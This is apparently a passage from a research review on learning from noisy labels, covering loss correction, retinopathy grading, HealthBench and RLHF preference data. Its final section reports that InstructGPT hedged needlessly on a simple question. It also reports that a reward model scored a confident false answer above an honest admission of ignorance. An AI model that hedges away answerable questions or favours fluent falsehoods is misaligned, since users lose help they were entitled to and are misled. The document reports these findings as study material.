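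The fine-tuning baseline may have been weaker than necessary. It changed only the last layer and ran for 4 million batches. If these held 32 images each, as in the first stage, the model went through the checked photographs about 3,000 times. A shorter run might have overfitted less. The gain in the class average was also only about half a point, so the result is stronger evidence that repair can work than that fine-tuning last is a mistake.

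### Gold loss correction

Gold loss correction, described in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018), is simpler than a cleaning network. It uses the trusted set to estimate a single table showing how often each true class receives each noisy label, then adjusts the loss to allow for these errors.

Suppose workers label photographs of lowered kerbs as pedestrian ramps or driveways. The developer first trains an ordinary network on their labels, so that it predicts what a worker would write, including mistakes. The developer then runs it on photographs that experts have labelled. On four true driveways, it gives "ramp" probabilities of 70%, 55%, 60% and 55%, which average 60%. On the true ramps, the average "ramp" probability is 90%. These averages give the following estimated table.

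| True class | Worker writes "ramp" | Worker writes "driveway" |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 90% | 10% |
| Driveway | 60% | 40% |

In general, if *A*ᵢ is the set of trusted examples with true class *i*, the estimated chance that such an example receives label *j* is

$$\widehat{C}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|} \sum_{x \in A_i} \widehat{p}(\text{label } j \mid x)$$

Averaging the network's probabilities matters here. All four driveways had a "ramp" probability above 50%, so counting predicted labels instead would have put the workers' error rate at 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues tried counting predicted labels and got highly biased tables and usually worse models.

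The developer now trains a new network. If it gives a photograph a probability *p* of being a ramp, the table predicts the worker's label:

$$P(\text{worker writes "ramp"}) = 0.9p + 0.6(1-p)$$

Training compares this prediction with the worker's actual label. Suppose *p* is 10%, so the formula gives a 63% chance that the worker writes "ramp", and the worker does. Ordinary training would push the network hard towards "ramp". The correction makes that push about one twentieth as strong, because a worker would probably have written "ramp" either way. A label of "driveway" would keep about three quarters of its usual effect.

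Ordinary training on these labels would produce a network that classifies most driveways as ramps. With the correction, the network fits the labels best when it gives driveways a ramp probability of zero, because the formula then predicts the 60% rate at which workers label driveways as ramps. So a small trusted set can correct an error that workers share, which pooling more of their labels would not remove. On the trusted photographs, the network trains on the experts' labels without correction.

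(Rodrigues and Pereira's crowd layer makes a similar correction for each worker, but without any trusted labels.)

### When the estimate fails

The table can be wrong if there are too few trusted examples of a class, or if the ordinary network predicts the workers' labels badly. It can also be wrong if the workers have information about the answer that isn't in the model's photograph. For example, they might be able to turn the street view and see a garage. Such extra information can't cause errors when the photograph alone determines the true class. And if workers called ramps and driveways "ramp" equally often, even a perfect table wouldn't help tell the two apart, because the workers' labels would contain no information about the difference.

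A bigger problem is that the table treats all driveways alike. Suppose workers always mislabel the 60% of driveways that have sloped sides, and never mislabel the others. The estimated table would be the same as before, but every sloped driveway would have the label "ramp", and the formula gives that label its highest probability when *p* is 100%. The corrected network therefore learns the workers' mistakes. Only the trusted photographs of sloped driveways would counteract this.

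Most of the published tests avoid the problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels themselves according to a table. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they changed a share of each class's labels to one particular wrong class and averaged the results over shares from 0% to 100%. With 5% of the labels trusted, the corrected network had an average error of 6.6%, compared with 53.3% without correction and 39.6% for training on the trusted labels alone. These averages make the method look better than it is, because they include cases where every label in a class is wrong in the same way, and such labels are as informative as correct ones to anyone who has the table.

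Gains were smaller when the noisy labels came from a weak image classifier, whose errors depended on the photograph. About 60% of these labels were wrong. Correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the labels trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted. On a million clothing photographs from online marketplaces, 50,000 of which people had labelled, the method reached 80.7% accuracy. A similar correction that estimated its table without the trusted labels reached 79.0%.

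These comparisons show that the table is useful, but not that it beats training on the noisy labels and then only on the trusted ones, because they do not include a network trained that way.

### Pavements: rules first, experts last

In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the expert labels for the final stage and improved the labels used in the first. They worked with Project Sidewalk, a website where volunteers use Google Street View to mark problems for people with mobility disabilities, such as obstacles and missing kerb ramps. Their model predicts whether a volunteer's mark is correct, so the site can warn volunteers while they are still looking at the spot.

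Experts had checked only a small share of the marks. For the rest, the researchers wrote eight rules about how volunteers behave and how streets are built. A kerb ramp marked in a residential area, far from any intersection, is probably a driveway. A mark is more likely to be right if the volunteer zoomed in first or added a comment, or if other volunteers marked the same spot. A program called Snorkel estimated how much to trust each rule from how the rules agreed and conflicted, much as Dawid and Skene's procedure does for people. It then combined the rules into a probability that each mark was correct.

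The first stage used about 196,000 of these probabilistic labels from Seattle, Chicago and Oradell, a New Jersey suburb. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately for each city on 200 expert-validated marks, 40 for each type of problem. Two project researchers had checked these marks together and agreed on every one. The table gives the results for the two cities where the paper reports both stages.

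| | Accuracy after first stage | Accuracy after fine-tuning | F1 after first stage | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 67.9% | 71.9% | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Oradell | 80.8% | 91.4% | 0.893 | 0.945 |

The 200 expert labels added 4 points of accuracy in Chicago and almost 11 in Oradell. The first-stage model also transferred fairly well without fine-tuning. It was right 78.3% of the time in Newberg, a small Oregon town that appeared in neither stage.

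Accuracy is a poor measure of the Chicago result, though. The model's precision and recall there imply that about 77% of the test marks were correct, so a program that approved every mark would have been more accurate than the fine-tuned model. The model is meant to catch mistakes, and the same figures imply that it caught about 38% of the wrong marks after the first stage and 45% after fine-tuning. About four in ten of the marks it flagged after fine-tuning were actually wrong.

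Volunteers in Chicago also shared a local error, often marking a kerb ramp as missing when it existed but lacked a tactile strip, the textured surface that warns blind pedestrians. Forty expert labels of missing ramps were evidently too few to correct this, since even after fine-tuning, the model's F1 score on missing ramps was only 0.494 in Chicago, compared with 0.966 in Seattle.

The first stage's contribution is less clear. In Seattle, the two-stage model scored 73.3% with 50 expert labels, outperforming several standard classifiers trained on up to 1,000. But those classifiers were different kinds of model, and Li and colleagues did not train their own model on expert labels alone, so some of its lead may be due to its design. They also did not try using the expert labels to correct the rules' output.

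### Relabelling the items most likely to be wrong

Developers can also reserve part of the budget for relabeling items that already have a label. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways to allocate 12,000 labels on four language tasks, simulating the purchases with datasets that already had several labels per item.

In their method, workers label 10,000 items once and the developer trains a model on the results. The model's loss is highest on items whose labels differ most from its predictions. Workers label each of the 1,000 highest-loss items two more times, the majority label replaces the original, and the developer trains the model again. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the models the researchers tried.

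| How to spend 12,000 labels | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label on each of 12,000 items | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| Three labels on each of 4,000 items | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| One label on each of 10,000 items, two more on 1,000 | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Collecting three labels per item gave the worst results on every task because it left the model with a third as many examples. Targeted relabelling beat single labels by less than a point, and its average lead was smaller than the typical variation between training runs on every task. A learned correction layer with no trusted labels did slightly better on offensive language (81.8) and inference (59.2).

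The choice of items to relabel seems to matter. In a test with one of the models, relabelling 1,000 random items gave lower scores on all four tasks than relabelling the surprising ones. It was also worse than using the same number of labels on new items. On the sentiment task, 57% of the items the method selected were mislabelled.

Chen and colleagues used crowd workers for the second opinions, and using experts instead would not fully solve shared error. In the kerb example, a network trained on the workers' labels gives driveways a 60% probability of being ramps. A correct label of "driveway" has a loss of 0.92, while a wrong label of "ramp" has a loss of 0.51, so the method would send the correct labels for checking and leave the wrong ones alone. New workers would overturn about a third of those correct labels. Experts would confirm them but would never see the wrong ones. A developer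 who suspects a shared error should probably have experts check some randomly chosen items.

### Does repair still win with pretrained models?

Veit and colleagues trained their image network from scratch on the noisy tags. Developers now usually start with a model already trained on a huge amount of other data, which considerably weakens the case for repairing labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weaker Than You Think*, using RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on eight English text datasets whose noisy labels came mostly from sources such as keyword rules. They compared plain fine-tuning on the noisy labels and then on the clean ones with more sophisticated methods, including one that learns to correct labels and one that learns how much weight to give each example.

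Many of the sophisticated methods trained only on noisy labels, but their developers had used clean labels, sometimes thousands, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues removed these clean labels, the methods did barely better than the noisy labels themselves. When they let every method also train on the clean labels, the sophisticated ones hardly beat plain two-stage training, even with only five clean examples per class.

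Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining steers a model towards general patterns in language instead of the shallow rules behind the noisy labels, and that a few clean examples which contradict those rules reduce the remaining bias. This fits with Veit and colleagues' worry about small clean sets, since a pretrained model doesn't have to learn its features from them. But the text datasets had between 2 and 18 classes, not 6,012, and Zhu and colleagues did not test gold loss correction or Veit's network. Fine-tuning on clean labels last could still be a poor choice where most classes have only a few checked examples.

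Training on clean labels alone often worked well too. On CoNLL-2003, the news collection from the previous section, fine-tuning on as few as 50 clean sentences beat one of the best noisy-label methods. Easy tasks may exaggerate how well clean labels do alone. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with more classes and more need for specialist knowledge. They found that in many settings a model needed over 1,000 clean labels to match one trained on noisy labels from carefully written rules. This is a reason to keep the noisy stage, but it doesn't settle whether to repair the noisy labels.

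Shared errors can still harm a pretrained model. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a pretrained text model on 2,818 examples labelled by a language model, for tasks such as sending support messages to the right department. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they replaced a fifth of the labels with random wrong answers. It fell by 7.4 points, to about 79.5%, when they instead used the wrong answer that models most often confused with the right one. The model achieved roughly the same accuracy with only 564 uncorrupted examples. These are single training runs, and the researchers used the test items to decide which answers were confusable, which may exaggerate the difference. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2022, that BERT performed well with artificial label noise but much worse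 with realistic errors that depended on the item.

Gold loss correction should also struggle with errors of that kind, and a recent comparison suggests that it does. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict whether an answer is good or bad. They kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest at a rate that varied from answer to answer. Their method estimates an error rate for each answer, adjusts these rates until the corrected labels match the clean labels on similar answers, and then uses the rates to correct the loss. For comparison, the table also includes SelectiveRM, which filters noisy labels without using a clean set.

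| Method | Clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold loss correction | 5% | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| SelectiveRM | none | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 5% | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The scores are R² on three public datasets of rated answers, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gold loss correction beat no correction on all three, but did worse than a method that used no clean labels. When Pan and colleagues replaced their separate error rates with a single rate for the whole dataset, CleanRM's score on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. So for reward models, it seems important that a repair can vary from item to item, as it could with Veit's cleaning network.

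The noise was simulated, however, and real raters may err in ways that are harder to infer from similar answers. Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with more than twenty other methods, but they left out the baseline that did so well for Zhu and colleagues, which here would be a reward model trained on the noisy labels and then fine-tuned on the clean 5%.

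## Grading eye disease: when experts disagree but can reach a verdict

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes can cause to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is among the leading causes of vision loss, but early detection and treatment can cut the risk of blindness by 95%. Screening programmes therefore photograph patients' retinas, and doctors or trained graders rate the photographs. Their grades are noisy enough that developers handle them much like crowd labels. A single doctor's grade is the cheap label, and a verdict that several retina specialists reach by adjudication is the expensive one.

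The usual scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, which means that fragile new blood vessels have begun to grow. If the only damage is a few microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that look like red dots, the grade is mild. If one of those dots is really a small haemorrhage, the grade is moderate. Moderate is the usual threshold for sending a patient to a specialist, so a few pixels can decide whether the patient is referred.

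### How often doctors agree

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) report in *Who Said What* that two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. Doctors who regraded a photograph later repeated their own grade 70.7% of the time. If they all applied the same standard inconsistently, one would expect about two thirds of the disagreement between doctors (29.3% out of 44.6%). The other third suggests lasting differences, such as different ideas of where "mild" ends.

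Specialists seem to be more consistent. *Examining the Role of Telemedicine in Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a small study in which a retina specialist repeated earlier judgements 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a general ophthalmologist and an optometrist. But specialists differ from one another, especially about diseased eyes. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists with no special training in grading assessed photographs from 335 screening visits. All three agreed on 110 patients, nearly all of whom had no retinopathy. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, they agreed on the severity of only two. Overall agreement can therefore be high simply because most of the eyes are healthy.

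### One output per doctor

A network can average out a doctor's inconsistencies if they are random. To show this, Guan and colleagues took 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits and changed 80% of the labels to a random wrong digit. A network trained on these labels misread only 8.23% of new pictures, compared with 1.01% for a network trained on correct labels.

They also worked out how many noisy labels are worth one correct label, using mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true class. If there are *K* equally common classes, a label is right with probability *a*, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, then

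$$I = \ln K + a \ln a + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

A correct label for one of ten digits carries ln 10, or about 2.30, nats of information. A label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044, so one correct label is worth about 52 noisy ones. By this estimate, 60,000 noisy labels should be worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results. This ratio holds only for random error, and a third of the doctors' disagreement does not look random.

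For the retina photographs, Guan and colleagues therefore gave individual doctors separate outputs. Their training set had 126,522 photographs, each graded by at least one of 54 ophthalmologists or final-year trainees. The 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs got their own outputs, and the rest shared one. All 31 outputs used the same image network. Training compared each output only with grades from the doctor or doctors it represented. For a new photograph, the system averaged all 31 predictions.

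Each doctor's output is computed from the features of the photograph, so it can represent a doctor who overgrades blurred images but is accurate on sharp ones. The crowd layer used for news text instead converts a single prediction into each worker's likely label with a fixed matrix.

In a second phase, the researchers froze the network and learned how much weight each doctor's output should get. If *I* is the set of doctors who graded a photograph, *p*ᵢ the prediction of doctor *i*'s output and *w*ᵢ its weight, the combined prediction during this phase is

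$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin I} w_i\, p_i}{\sum_{i \notin I} w_i}$$

and training compares it with the average grade from the doctors in *I*. Suppose doctor A graded a photograph "moderate", and the outputs for doctors B and C, who did not grade it, give "moderate" probabilities of 70% and 30%. With equal weights the combined prediction is 50%, which is a loss of 0.69. Weights of 75% for B and 25% for C would raise it to 60% and lower the loss to 0.51, so training shifts weight towards B.

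Three retina specialists graded the 3,547 test photographs, then discussed them until they agreed. No doctor who graded the test photographs also supplied training grades, so the model could not score well by copying the panel's habits.

| Training | Wrong grade out of five | Wrong on "moderate or worse" |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| Grades adjusted for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% |
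| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |
| One output per doctor, weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% | 9.12% |

Giving each doctor a separate output and learning how to weight those outputs removed about 115 of roughly 845 wrong grades, without any adjudicated labels in training. Estimating each doctor's reliability first and training on the adjusted grades, an approach that follows Dawid and Skene, made almost no difference. As with the news text, modelling the labellers separately helped more than finding a better way to merge their labels.

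The gain was much smaller on the validation set, where the labels were ordinary ophthalmologists' grades and the error fell only from 9.71% to 9.35%. The two sets came from partly different sources, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The method also favours outputs that help predict other doctors' grades, so it gives no credit to a doctor who alone recognises a subtle lesion. This limit would be hard to detect with ordinary grades.

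Guan and colleagues also found that training a network on more detailed labels made it better at answering a simpler question. A network trained on all five grades was wrong about whether disease was "moderate or worse" 9.92% of the time, while one trained only on that yes-or-no question was wrong 11.27% of the time. The improvement required no extra work from the doctors.

### What the adjudicated images did

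In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used adjudicated grades during development as well as for testing. They trained the network on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades, then used 3,737 adjudicated photographs (0.22% of that number) to choose settings such as the image resolution, the learning rate, the network design and the thresholds for each grade. They write that this small set of adjudicated grades allowed "substantial improvements in algorithm performance". They did not fine-tune the model on the adjudicated photographs, and they list training on adjudicated grades as future work.

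The training grades came from the graders of a screening network called EyePACS and from a smaller group of ophthalmologists. The model learned to predict each group's grades separately, much as Guan's network did for individual doctors.

The researchers tested the resulting model on another 1,958 photographs, of which 1,813 were clear enough to grade. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random photograph with moderate or worse retinopathy above a random one without it.

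| Model | Scored against the specialists' majority vote | Scored against the adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model, higher resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 is large, but the new model also had far more training photographs and a newer network design. Krause and colleagues did not also choose settings using ordinary grades for comparison, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from the adjudicated images.

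A separate comparison, on mild or worse retinopathy, gives better evidence of the adjudicated grades' value. Raising the image resolution seemed to improve the AUC by less than 1% when the model was scored against the majority vote, but against the adjudicated grades the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. At the old resolution a microaneurysm could be smaller than one pixel, and at the new one it covered about seven. The majority vote had probably missed many microaneurysms, so a model that detected them had correct answers scored as errors. A developer with only the majority vote might have kept the low resolution. A few thousand expert labels can therefore be useful even if the model never trains on them.

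### Which errors the panel removed

The three retina specialists graded the test photographs independently before discussing them. Individually, they found only 74% to 82% of the cases that the panel's final verdict classed as moderate or worse retinopathy, though they rarely raised false alarms. Their majority vote found 88%. The discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 photographs, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

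Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the panel's verdict on 193 of them. A retina specialist assigned a likely cause to each disagreement.

| Cause | Photographs | Ophthalmologists too low | Ophthalmologists too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
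| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Missed microaneurysms are mostly oversights, and a colleague can correct them by pointing at the dot. Mistaking an artefact for a lesion is closer to a shared error. Dust or a flaw in the lens can leave the same lesion-like mark on many photographs, so several doctors can make the same mistake many times. Adding more such doctors to the vote would not help much, but the panel could recognise the pattern.

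In other disagreements, the written definitions left no single correct grade. They did not settle whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe, so the specialists agreed on sharper definitions and then applied them. For macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina, some specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre and others only those within one. (The disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye.) The panel settled on one disc diameter for the test set, but the adjudicated set used for choosing settings had been graded using two. Specialists could agree perfectly under either rule, so agreement alone can't show which is better.

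### Does discussion find the truth?

Higher-resolution images give mixed evidence that the panel noticed real lesions. For mild or worse retinopathy, they raised the model's AUC by 0.032 against the panel's verdicts and by less than 0.01 against the majority vote, even though the model had learned only from ordinary grades. One would expect this if the lesions were real. For moderate or worse retinopathy, however, higher resolution alone raised the AUC slightly less against the panel's verdicts (0.018) than against the majority vote (0.026). The individual specialists' scores are weaker evidence, because the researchers measured them against verdicts the same three people had reached together.

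The main objection is that a panel may converge on the view of its most senior or most insistent member. Krause and colleagues' data partly fit both this explanation and the alternative, that discussion corrects oversights. In 80 photographs, most of the three specialists initially saw no retinopathy, but the panel's final verdict was mild or moderate. At least two specialists therefore accepted disease that at most one panel member had reported. The third may have pointed to a lesion they had overlooked, or may have argued harder. The final verdicts were also closest to one specialist's original grades. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences in grade more heavily, was 0.91 between that specialist and the panel, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two. But that specialist had missed 18% of the cases that the panel finally graded moderate or worse, so the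 others did not simply adopt their colleague's first impressions.

Some researchers design the procedure to limit deference. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, radiologists adjudicated remotely, in a random order each round. They could read one another's comments but not see who wrote them. A majority vote settled any disagreements that remained after the last round. By contrast, the specialists who graded Krause's test set met face to face.

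Training graders together raises a similar difficulty. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* reports that agreement between paired graders reached a kappa of 0.91 after eight consensus meetings, with a senior specialist settling their differences. Agreement would rise whether the graders became more accurate or learned the senior specialist's habits.

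Adjudication also leaves errors uncorrected when all three specialists make the same one, because Krause's panel discussed only photographs on which they disagreed. All three would miss the same case about 1% of the time if their misses were independent. The true rate is probably higher, because a faint lesion is hard for any specialist to see, but it can't be calculated from the final verdicts.

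### Checks from outside the panel

A different kind of scan can expose errors that all the graders share. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures the thickness of the retina, so it detects the swelling of macular oedema directly. Graders looking at an ordinary flat photograph have to infer the swelling from signs such as fatty deposits.

*Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* compared three retina specialists' readings of photographs with OCT results. The specialists found 82% to 85% of the eyes with swelling at the centre, but correctly cleared only 45% to 50% of the eyes without it. All three had similarly high rates of false alarms, so discussion probably would not have fixed the problem. A model trained to predict the OCT result from the photograph found 85% of the eyes with swelling and correctly cleared 80% of the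 others. The photographs evidently contained information that the specialists did not know how to use, and a model trained to copy the specialists would probably not have learned to use it either.

Graders can also agree closely while missing the same patients. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway*, an ophthalmologist and a nurse or optometrist agreed when grading photographs for oedema (weighted kappa 0.91), but photography identified only 70.3% of the 37 participants whose OCT scans showed oedema.

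Grades could also be checked against the later course of the disease. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* ranks a "prognostic standard", whose grades are known to relate to clinical outcomes, above the grades of a reading centre without that link. Three experts still graded the images and took a majority vote, but they used severity scales that earlier research had linked to later vision loss. That research validates the scales more than any particular grade. Following each patient would test individual grades, but it would take years, and successful treatment would prevent some of the outcomes the grades predict.

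Such checks remain uncommon. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test AI systems for eye images. In most, the answers came from people grading the same image that the system received, so an error that experts share would count as the right answer. Only a small subset used another kind of imaging or findings from routine care. Of the 167 datasets, 17% had a single grader, and only 25% were known to have had three or more.

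### HealthBench: physicians grading a chatbot

Adjudication is harder for labels on a chatbot's medical advice because there is no lesion to point to. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores such advice with physicians' checklists. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares its own Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

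To test this grader, OpenAI had physicians judge some answers using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether the answer sends someone in an emergency to hospital. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements. They covered 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

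That makes agreement look better than it is. Physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' actual agreement is a kappa of roughly 0.37, close to that of the Glasgow intensive-care consultants.

OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, whose scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) independently reran the grader and got 0.707. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which makes it a reasonable substitute for one more physician. But a grader that shares physicians' errors could get the same score.

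Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Only 2.4% of the variation in judgements came from some physicians being generally stricter than others, and 15.8% came from differences between criteria. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% of cases in which the medical question was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on whether an answer handles an open question well.

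Better-written conversations might therefore remove some of the disagreement, but missing information explained only about 3% of its variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so slips can't be separated from lasting differences of view, although they could be for the retina photographs. And 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed, nobody broke the tie.

OpenAI used more adjudication in a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions (*InclusionMed*, 2026) and adjusts scores for answer length. *HealthBench Professional*, the paper that introduced it, reports that three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated the criteria for each case. They adjudicated what a good answer should contain, which may differ from what a good physician would write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its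 new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI built the test and chose many of the cases because they were difficult, so these scores are weak evidence about ordinary practice.

Clinical guidelines offer a partial outside check on the criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared all 1,135 criteria with published guidelines and set aside 150 that were not about medicine. The guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 and contradicted 28, and most of the rest concerned points the guidelines did not cover. Experts also write the guidelines, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than a scan would be. A language model did most of the comparison, and the researchers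 allow for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria, which is about as many as the contradictions it found.

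## Training chat assistants on crowd workers' preferences

HealthBench used physicians to test finished chatbots, but two influential early chat assistants were trained on paid workers' preferences, with no expert stage afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI each described one of these assistants in 2022. Both companies used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from the workers' comparisons and the assistant is then trained against that model. Both assistants are long out of date, but the companies recorded how they collected the labels in enough detail to compare the method with two-stage training.

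### Two assistants from 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had workers chat with Anthropic's language models about any task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

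*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors first wrote example answers, which the company used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked the fine-tuned model's answers to other people's prompts.

| | Anthropic's assistant | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, and freelancers from Upwork | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI |
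| How the researchers chose them | Spot checks of their writing | A screening test |
| Task | Choose between two replies in their own conversation | Rank four to nine answers to a prompt |
| Amount | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reviewed their Mechanical Turk workers, they found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. They judged workers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because they expected people who write well to judge answers well too. They did not remove anyone for choosing differently from the researchers. OpenAI, by contrast, tested applicants on how often they agreed with its researchers, as well as on how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts.

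A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, and InstructGPT's rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million in total. They are much less informative than the same number of separate judgements, because one person made all 36 in one sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented this.

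### How often the workers agreed

InstructGPT's labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with about half expected by chance. OpenAI also hired a second group without the test and used their judgements only for evaluation. Labellers in this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening did not obviously make the labels more consistent.

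Researchers are not much more consistent than paid labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which compared summaries of the same text, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. As with the retina specialists, discussion may have led them to the better answer or just to the same one.

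The summarisation project also found that taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers were equally accurate and made only independent errors, the expected figure would be about 78%. Much of the labellers' disagreement therefore looks like random error. This calculation can't detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share, because those count as agreement.

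Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, even after Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. This figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. The reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Richie and colleagues found the same effect with simulated annotators, where a model learned the annotators' common pattern without their random errors.

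Ouyang and colleagues tested how much of that pattern their labellers shared. They split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. The labellers evidently shared many preferences, and presumably some mistakes too.

### Whose judgement the assistant learns

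These assistants were trained to match the workers' own preferences, not an expert's judgement. Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group of people, and they don't claim that these were the right people to ask. The group consisted of the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who supplied prompts.

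Written instructions can also lead labellers to make the same error. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the researchers suspect this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

The workers' preferences are a poor target when the quality of an answer depends on facts they do not check. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, it compared two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admitted that it did not know and suggested a web search. The other reply was detailed and fluent, but wrongly stated that there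 are 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward model gave the wrong answer a much higher score. In its two other confident mistakes on the same test, it also scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the false election answer themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

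Neither company trained its reward model on expert labels in a final stage. Bai and colleagues trained theirs in two stages, first on forum votes and then on the crowd workers' comparisons. For about five weeks, they also retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly weekly, using new comparisons of the latest assistants' replies. Such retraining helps when the assistant starts writing kinds of answers that were missing from the reward model's training data, as long as workers can tell the good ones from the bad.

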